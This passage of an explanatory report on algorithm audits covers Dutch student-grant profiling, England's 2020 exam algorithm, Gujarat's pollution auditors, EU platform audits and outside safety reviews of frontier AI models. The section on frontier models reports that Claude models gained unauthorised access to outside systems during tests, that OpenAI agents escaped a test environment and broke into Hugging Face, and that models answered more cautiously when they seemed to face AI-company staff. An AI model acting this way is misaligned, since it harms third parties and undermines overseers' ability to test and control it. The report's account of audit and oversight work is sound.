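Algorithm Audit had considered the same neighbourhood data and rejected them because students are not spread across neighbourhoods in the same way as the rest of the population. A student in an area where half the residents have a migration background does not necessarily have a 50 per cent chance of having one. Algorithm Audit's first report therefore gave no figures on migration background. The estimates of race used at Upstart had a similar weakness.

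Algorithm Audit received better data in May 2024. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It gave Algorithm Audit only group totals for more than 300,000 students, rounded to the nearest ten so that nobody could identify a student. Algorithm Audit did not test the differences for statistical significance because the data covered everyone who received the grant on the chosen dates, not a sample.

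| Students with a non-European background compared with students of Dutch origin | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high risk score | 2.0 times | 0.9 times |
| Chance that staff selected them for a check | 6.2 times | 3.6 times |

In 2014 they were also three times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong.

The figure of 0.9 for 2019 is misleading as evidence that the profile was unbiased. Students whose parents' address was unknown, including many born outside Europe, went into a separate category. The children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories that year. The population had also changed, because from 2015 new students in higher education no longer received the grant, and most of those who still did were in vocational training.

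Most of the disparity arose when staff selected students, after the computer had rated them. Among students whom the profile had rated high-risk in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected by staff as students of Dutch origin. An auditor who examined only the formula would have missed this. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and pointed to the instructions, such as the one to skip student houses. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the bias in the staff's selection arose.

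The result also depended on the choice of criterion. The 2014 totals imply that DUO selected roughly 3.2 per cent of students with a non-European background and 0.5 per cent of students of Dutch origin. PwC's method gives a ratio of about 0.16, which is a clear failure. An auditor could instead compare the shares of students not selected, as New York's auditors compare the shares of applicants who succeed. Those shares are 96.8 and 99.5 per cent, so the ratio is 0.97, which is a clear pass. When a system harms a small share of people, comparing the shares it does not harm will almost always make it look fair.

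Auditors can look for warning signs even without data on origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that, without demographic data, searches for groups of similar students whom a system treats unusually. Algorithm Audit tried this method on DUO's profile, and the results agreed with those from the national statistics.

### Whether the factors predicted misuse

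A difference in treatment can be lawful if it is suitable, necessary and proportionate, so it mattered whether the three factors predicted misuse. DUO's ordinary checks could not show whether they did. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students each contain 40 who misuse the grant. If DUO visits 300 students in the first group and 50 in the second, chosen at random within each, it will catch about 12 in the first and 2 in the second. Misuse will then appear six times as common in the first group, although the rate is the same in both.

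DUO had two random samples, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Algorithm Audit used them to compare rates of misuse between pairs of categories with a Z-test, which divides the observed gap by the gap that chance would typically produce. In an invented example, 8 of 100 students in one category and 6 of 200 in another misused the grant, a gap of 5 percentage points. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.6 points, so the result is 5 ÷ 2.6 = 1.9, above the usual limit of 1.64 for a test in one direction. Algorithm Audit repeated the comparisons with Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better.

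Age did not predict misuse in either sample. Education did in 2014 but not in 2017. Only distance was consistently linked to misuse, mainly in certain bands, including very short and very long distances. These results show that DUO lacked evidence for its factors. They cannot show that the factors were useless, because fewer than 4 per cent of the sampled students had misused the grant, so the tests relied on about 25 cases. Algorithm Audit said a larger sample might change the result.

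The best argument for the old system is that 35 to 39 per cent of its checks in 2014 and 2019 uncovered misuse, about ten times the rate in the random samples. But this rate reflects the scores and the staff's selection together, so it does not justify any single factor. The profile also failed to flag 74 per cent of the students who had misused the grant when PwC applied it to the random samples. It missed nine out of ten misusers in high-migration areas and half of those elsewhere, though these figures too come from very few people.

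### The apology and the refunds

On 1 March 2024 the government published both reviews and apologised. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) based its finding of indirect discrimination on PwC's work. After the apology, national statistics showed that the disparity was worse than PwC had thought.

The reviews also affected students' legal position. In *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), a letter to parliament dated 11 November, the minister wrote that the checks had discriminated without justification and that courts would probably reject the evidence from home visits. Algorithm Audit's analysis of the random samples supported this by showing that age and education were poor predictors. A court in Overijssel had already rejected such evidence on 29 October in a case brought by a student, and about 80 other cases were pending. Students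 who had lost or never appealed would not normally have been able to reopen their cases, but the minister expected that DUO would have to reopen them on request because the discrimination had come to light only through the two reviews.

The minister decided, without waiting for the requests, that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment it had imposed on about 10,000 students after these checks between 2012 and June 2023. The government set aside €61 million, including €14 million for carrying out the work. The minister acknowledged that some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant.

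The Dutch data protection authority had been investigating on its own initiative since July 2023. Computable reports that the authority found the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the authority published its findings on the same day as the minister's letter.

Refunds began in September 2025. In April 2026 the government accepted liability for further harm, and Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the compensation. The government will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty. The roughly 10,000 who were penalised can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. The scheme will cost about €80 million, roughly half of it in running costs, and the government expects to finish in 2030. DUO will handle the claims itself, although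 some students doubt that it can be objective.

Journalists and the lawyers who spoke to them stopped the profile and forced the government to order the reviews. The reviews led to the apology and provided much of the legal basis for the refunds. Court cases brought by students added pressure, because without a general refund the government would have lost the cases one at a time.

In June 2023 DUO switched to random checks, which treat students equally but are inefficient. At the rates in the earlier samples, DUO needs about 27 checks to find one case of misuse, compared with fewer than three under the old system. The ministry has not ruled out another risk-based algorithm. It has promised that independent experts will test any such algorithm and that it will be checked periodically once in use. Work on the new process was still under way in April 2026. But a state commission on discrimination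 and racism has advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In England, outside experts offered to examine a grading algorithm before it was used. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so Ofqual used the algorithm to keep results close to those of earlier years.

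For most classes, the formula ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranking. It worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade in a subject:

predicted share = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. The other terms adjust for a stronger or weaker class. The share expected to get the grade, based on students' earlier exam results, is *q* for this year's students and *p* for past students. The proportion of this year's students whose earlier results are known is *r*. Suppose *c* is 10 per cent for the top grade, *q* is 9 per cent, *p* is 4 per cent and *r* is 1. The predicted share is 15 per cent, so in a class of 20 the three highest-ranked students get the top grade, even if the teacher recommended it for six.

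An outstanding student at a school with poor past results could therefore lose a grade because of how earlier students had done. Small classes had too few past results to show a reliable pattern, so Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and gave them some weight for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but it left teachers' more generous grades in place for small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of top grades rose more at private schools than at state comprehensives.

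In April 2020 the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians, offered Ofqual two independent experts. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The society objected that it could stop them from commenting on the model for about five years, and the experts did not take part. Ofqual had good reason for secrecy before results day, since a leak could have let schools work out grades early. That reason no longer applied once students had their results, which is when independent comment would have been most useful.

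Ofqual tested the formula on results from 2019, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. This made the formula look more accurate than it could be with teachers' rankings. Independent statisticians might have pressed Ofqual on this before the results came out, but they could not have made any formula predict how each student would have done in the cancelled exams.

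Students received their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' grades, and students protested. Four days later, public anger rather than an audit led the government and Ofqual to withdraw the calculated grades and let students keep their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade if it was higher.

### Certificates and ratings for AI in schools

Schools that buy AI products can consult several voluntary schemes, most of which rely on documents. Digital Promise, an American non-profit, certifies products as responsibly designed after reviewing developers' evidence on matters such as bias, privacy and human oversight. 1EdTech, a membership organisation for education technology, offers a questionnaire on generative AI and data that suppliers complete themselves. In England the Department for Education publishes safety standards for generative AI products,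 including filtering and privacy, which set out what it expects of suppliers but are not a certificate. The EU's rules on high-risk AI in education, unlike these schemes, are law.

In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, tested AI assistants for teachers by asking for plans to deal with a badly behaved student, changing only the student's name. Some assistants gave different advice for names associated with Black students than for names associated with white students. The difference appeared only when the testers compared many plans, so a teacher who asked for one plan would not have noticed it. This black-box test examined only the assistants' output and did not measure whether pupils learn more.

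Another kind of label covers evidence that a product helps pupils learn. American education law sorts this evidence into four tiers, and several organisations issue badges showing which tier a product has reached. The top tier requires a well-run randomised trial, while the lowest requires only a plausible, research-based reason to expect a benefit and a plan to study the effects. A school therefore needs to check the tier, because a product can carry a badge without having been shown to help pupils.

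## Outside safety reviews of general-purpose AI models

An AI teaching assistant in a school, a chatbot at a bank and a program that writes up doctors' notes may all run on the same general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A fault in that model can affect every product that runs on it. The school can test the finished product, as Common Sense Media did when it changed the student's name, but it cannot examine the model's training, read the developer's incident records or check how well the developer guards the model against theft. On these matters, banks, hospitals and schools have to rely on the developer's word or on an outsider to whom the developer has given access.

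Outside reviewers of general-purpose AI models mostly examine safety. A bias auditor compares results between groups, whereas a safety reviewer asks whether a model could cause serious harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards are good enough to prevent it. The worst of these harms have not happened, so the reviewer has to judge an argument about the risk instead of counting cases. A model could score men's and women's loan applications identically and still help a thief break into the bank's computers, so a good result in one kind of examination is little evidence of a good result in the other.

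### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic assessed the dangers posed by its Claude models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

Anthropic based its case on eight claims, mostly about the models' abilities, their aims or the safeguards around them. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. It also thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, unnoticed misalignment across all its behaviour, citing its experience with earlier models, its training of the new ones and its test results. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe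 in most cases. If the model had hidden misalignment across all its behaviour, however, Anthropic called prevention only "somewhat likely".

A simplified calculation shows how these parts fit together:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is misaligned × chance that a misaligned model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that the safeguards then fail

With invented figures of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. It is low even though the model may well be misaligned and the safeguards work only half the time. If the next model is much more capable and the middle figure rises to 50 per cent, the risk rises to 5 per cent, even if the other two stay the same. In practice the safeguards would probably fail more often too, because a more capable model is better at evading them.

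### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, a non-profit that tests general-purpose models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, which included material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to small changes in wording and method, but METR kept all its conclusions.

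METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put much less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training. It called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review still cannot examine those examples.

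In terms of the calculation above, METR trusted the middle figure and had doubts about the other two. This offers some reassurance about the models of July 2026 but very little about later ones. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by Anthropic's document, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought, partly because of extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

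METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in May on Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its models were used, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public version after the review. A customer who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic, which is true of both reviews, would badly overestimate how well Anthropic had made its case.

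The October reviewers also had less to work with than earlier reviewers. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted draft, received written answers and interviewed staff. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) got answers to more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

### Closer access and heavier redaction

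Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can still require some redactions.

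METR published its first results under closer access in November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

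The public could read the conclusions but little of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The lightweight review in October had appeared without redactions. Deeper access can make an audit better informed but harder for others to check, because a reviewer who sees more confidential information will usually have more to leave out.

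Having to prepare evidence for METR, an outside reviewer, has exposed at least one gap in Anthropic's own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

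### Why companies restrict access, and the replies

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that access can expose personal data. Even someone who can only send questions to a model may be able to extract some of its training data or use the answers to train a rival model.

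An auditor who holds a company's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

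Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their own systems. An AI company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This is a good answer to a company that refuses to let an auditor in, but it does not settle how much the public should be able to read afterwards.

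In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so any verdict is a scientific judgement, and other scientists need the evidence to decide whether they agree. Publishing it would also let companies learn from one another's safety work and help outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

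Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, is unconvinced, telling Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that redactions would be "a political and commercial question". The November redactions illustrate her point. Keeping research secrets from rivals may well be good for safety if the industry is moving too fast, as Amodei believes. But it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason was behind a particular redaction. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, so that at least some people with power over the company would see the evidence.

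### When data can replace deeper access

If a company won't let an auditor look inside its model, the auditor might ask for more data instead. Goyal and colleagues tested when that works by simulating audits. They varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing capacity the auditor's method had.

In each simulation, the auditor is a small neural network called a probe, which receives the information the access level allows and estimates what the audit is meant to find out. The researchers train the probe on cases with known answers, then test it on new ones. They repeat this for many combinations of the three resources, keep the best result for each, and draw curves through the combinations with equal results. For example, a probe that receives only a model's decisions might need 80 queries to do as well as one that also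 receives the underlying scores and makes 40. Both combinations would then lie on the same curve, and the auditor could exchange access for queries at that rate.

| Task for the auditor | Models in the experiment | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small models | Data and computing capacity |
| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small models | Access, especially to the layers nearest the input |
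| Detect lies | Four large language models | The first step into the model's internal layers |

Basic statistics helps explain the result for group gaps. An auditor can measure a gap more accurately by submitting more applications. If a model approves about half of each group and the auditor submits *n* applications from each, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about √(0.5/*n*), which is 10 percentage points with 50 applications from each group and 5 points with 200.

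More queries do not help against a developer who cheats. If an auditor submits a woman's loan application and the developer returns the model's answer to an otherwise identical application from a man, the measured gap between men and women will be zero however many applications the auditor sends. But the model's internal activity carries traces of the application it actually processed, which is probably why access to the layers nearest the input helped so much.

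Once the probe had some internal access, extra data and computing capacity modestly improved its detection of lies. On kinds of lie the probes had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, but more computing capacity did. An auditor can apparently learn a pattern deep inside a model that fits one kind of deception but misses another.

These exchange rates are not ready for use in a real negotiation. The first two experiments used small models the researchers had trained themselves, and the probes were trained on correct answers that a real auditor would not have. Another method might do better with the same resources. But if a regulator is checking a bank's model for bias, the results give it good reason to ask for more complete lending records before demanding the model's internal workings. They also suggest that a safety reviewer who suspects deception should not accept extra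 data as a substitute for examining the inside of the model.

### The limits of reviews by invitation

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, have government backing. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Edwards told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees was likely to lead to "cultural capture".

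METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which suggests that it has not been captured so far. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can say that monitoring is weak but cannot make Anthropic improve it or delay a release.

Other companies have also allowed outside reviews on their own terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

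Three people for six days is very little for an incident of that size. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff more than they need files, because even a million documents can be useless.

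Models can also mislead a reviewer. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be talking to them. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, which newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

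Reviews can also be out of date by the time they appear. METR's October review assessed models dated 15 July and appeared 97 days later. The company's pace of development had roughly doubled in a year, so a hospital that chose a model in late October could easily have been buying one newer than those METR assessed.

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a system meant to address many of these weaknesses. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk at every leading developer: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as dependence on chatbots or encouragement of self-harm. Unintended behaviour, which includes false medical information, matters to hospitals, information security to banks, and social effects to schools. The proposal has no separate category for unequal treatment of groups,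 so all three would still need bias audits of the products they use.

Brundage and colleagues set out four assurance levels. They recommend the first, which they equate with the best practice of early 2026, as a baseline for all leading developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An auditor at the second level sees more confidential information, relies less on what the company says and examines the whole organisation. METR's October review of Anthropic's document falls well short of the second level, but METR's work inside the company since then looks closer to it.

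To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors could choose their own tests and measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An oversight board, modelled on the American one for the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

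Each finding would also list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. Under this rule, METR's agreement that the risk was low would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic had a model whose capabilities were no longer limited in the same way. Automated checks would test for such changes between full audits.

The proposal's many authors include three METR staff and people from other organisations that could carry out such audits, so some of them would gain work from it. To make companies take part, they suggest measures including audit requirements in government purchasing, especially for health and defence. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine, but do not settle on one.

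## Who chooses and pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and platform audits in the EU

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that reports bad news with one that doesn't. This matters even if nobody takes a bribe. A careful auditor that asks for more data and takes longer will charge more, and may lose clients to one that does less.

*Outsider Oversight* collects evidence of such effects from older kinds of audit. Car owners tend to abandon emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and financial auditors do worse work for clients who might later buy other services from them. But these comparisons can mislead, because clients with something to hide may seek out lenient auditors. A better test is to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of auditees and compare them with the rest, as four economists did with pollution auditors in India.

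### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the western Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid only about $480 for an audit, and a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile factory. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

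*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with Gujarat's regulator, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

| | Old system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory hires one | The researchers assign one at random |
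| Fee | About $480 on average, paid by the factory | About $900, fixed in advance and paid from a central fund |
| Re-checks | None, as far as auditors know | A second team repeats a random fifth of the measurements, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

To set the reward, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with those of the second team:

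error = (auditor's reading − second team's reading) / standard deviation of the second team's readings

If the auditor reported 140 units of a pollutant, the second team found 220 and the standard deviation was 100, the error was −0.8. The researchers averaged the errors across pollutants and paid the more accurate half of auditors the highest fee. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, but auditors had much more reason to underreport pollution than to overreport it.

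Towards the end of the second year, the second team also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories had reported 73 per cent of their readings as between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious. Only 19 per cent of the second team's readings fell in that range. The second team found 59 per cent of readings above the limit, compared with the 7 per cent the auditors had reported.

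The table gives the results for all pollutants together, worked out from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the second team | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Assigned auditors still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the second team's measurements.

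Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories assigned to it than at factories that had hired it. This difference cannot come from better auditors joining the new system. The firms could evidently measure pollution properly but had little reason to when factories hired them.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings at factories in the old system, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues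 thought the readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because factories slightly over it were unlikely to face severe penalties even if an auditor reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit.

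### Which change mattered most

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depended on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and still measured nothing. Re-checks would have had less effect if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. An assigned auditor who was paid too little could not have afforded to take the measurements.

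Two further results suggest that the re-checks and the reward for accuracy each had a separate effect. Pollution readings reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the reward began. Audit firms whose work the second team had recently re-checked also reported more accurately at factories still under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Neither result comes from a randomized comparison, so other changes at the same time could be responsible.

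In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments, so neither factories nor officials choose the auditor, and factories pay a fixed fee.

A decade later, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But they also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and honest audit reports will achieve little if the boards lack the staff to act on them.

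### What carries over to AI

A pollution reading has an agreed true value, which a second team can check with the same equipment. Some AI audit findings can be checked the same way. Once a regulator has specified the records and the formula, an impact ratio has one correct value. A second auditor with the same data would have caught the impossible ratios in New York's bias audits within minutes. A hospital could ask another team to recalculate how many sepsis cases its alarm missed.

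Many fairness questions have no such answer. Two honest auditors can disagree about a lending model because they chose different measures of fairness. Upstart and its monitor agreed on the test results but disputed whether a fairer model was accurate enough. Paying auditors for "accuracy" here would reward them for agreeing with whoever does the re-check. A regulator can avoid this by choosing the measure in advance, but it then makes the value judgement itself. METR's view that the risk from Anthropic's models was low presents the same difficulty, because no second measurement can confirm it.

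AI audits also differ from pollution audits in practical ways. In Gujarat's new system, the second team usually arrived about ten days after the auditor. A factory's boiler changes little in that time, but a company may replace its AI model, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. Gujarat also had around 40 audit firms making simple, routine one-day visits. Few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business.

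The fall in pollution also required a regulator that punished bad results. New York's law on hiring tools sets no pass mark, so randomly assigned auditors might produce more accurate figures there without changing how employers hire. Random assignment doesn't help when a company ignores the duty to be audited. About 30 per cent of the factories in Gujarat submitted no audit in a given year, and the share was similar under both systems.

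### How the EU audits large platforms

The European Union chose the arrangement that had failed in Gujarat. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online services on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. These audits cover some of the most widely used AI systems, including the recommender systems that select the posts and videos people see.

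The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out detailed rules. The platform selects the auditor, signs the contract and checks the auditor's independence, including any consultancy work that could create a conflict of interest. It must give the auditor access to its documents, staff, data and algorithms, and may not influence the methods or conclusions. On paper, these auditors have much better access than New York's bias auditors.

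For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the audit missed no important error. The criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark should be better, the conclusion is still "positive with comments". The *Internet Regulation Updater* from Deloitte, which audits LinkedIn, notes that the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own.

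Nineteen companies published the first audits in late 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that most of the big platforms chose one of the "big four" accountancy firms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not an accountancy firm.

### Three obligations, three kinds of evidence

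*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these first audits on three duties. Platforms must let users change how content is recommended to them, including by choosing an option that does not use profiling. They must not use profiling to target ads at minors. They also must not target ads at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

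| | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked all year |
| Ads and minors | Said it had validated how YouTube identifies minors, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok works out users' ages, because of a Commission investigation |
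| Ads and sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Pointed to contracts that make others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the platform blocks ads containing banned keywords |

Most of these checks would miss obvious ways to break the rule. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult if the auditor accepts stated ages. Checking the menu of targeting options does not reveal that an advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" may be able to reach much the same people through an interest in sugar-free recipes, just as a lender can use a postcode as a proxy for race.

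TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that its evidence fell short, while YouTube and Meta's Facebook and Instagram received positive ones on evidence that was no better. Four audits by two firms are too few to establish a pattern, and Solarova and colleagues read only the published versions, so the confidential ones may contain fuller tests. But a platform that noticed this difference would have a reason to avoid candid auditors, and the DSA lets it choose its auditor.

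The researchers want auditors to add tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts pose as people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests. The accounts use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days while the auditor counts the ads that match their interests. If the minors' accounts don't see significantly fewer such ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors.

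That rule is too crude, because a small test can miss a real difference between the age groups, and a platform that profiled minors half as much as adults might pass. A better test would compare minors with different interests. Suppose some accounts have watched gaming videos and others have watched beauty videos, and then all of them watch the same films. If 30 per cent of the ads shown to the gaming accounts are for games, compared with 10 per cent for the beauty accounts, the platform is probably using what it learned from their earlier viewing.

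Solarova and colleagues concede that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, that existing tests are hard to replicate and that each platform needs its own software. Such tests also cannot cover a platform's security or management, so they would supplement the hired auditor's work.

### The charge of audit-washing

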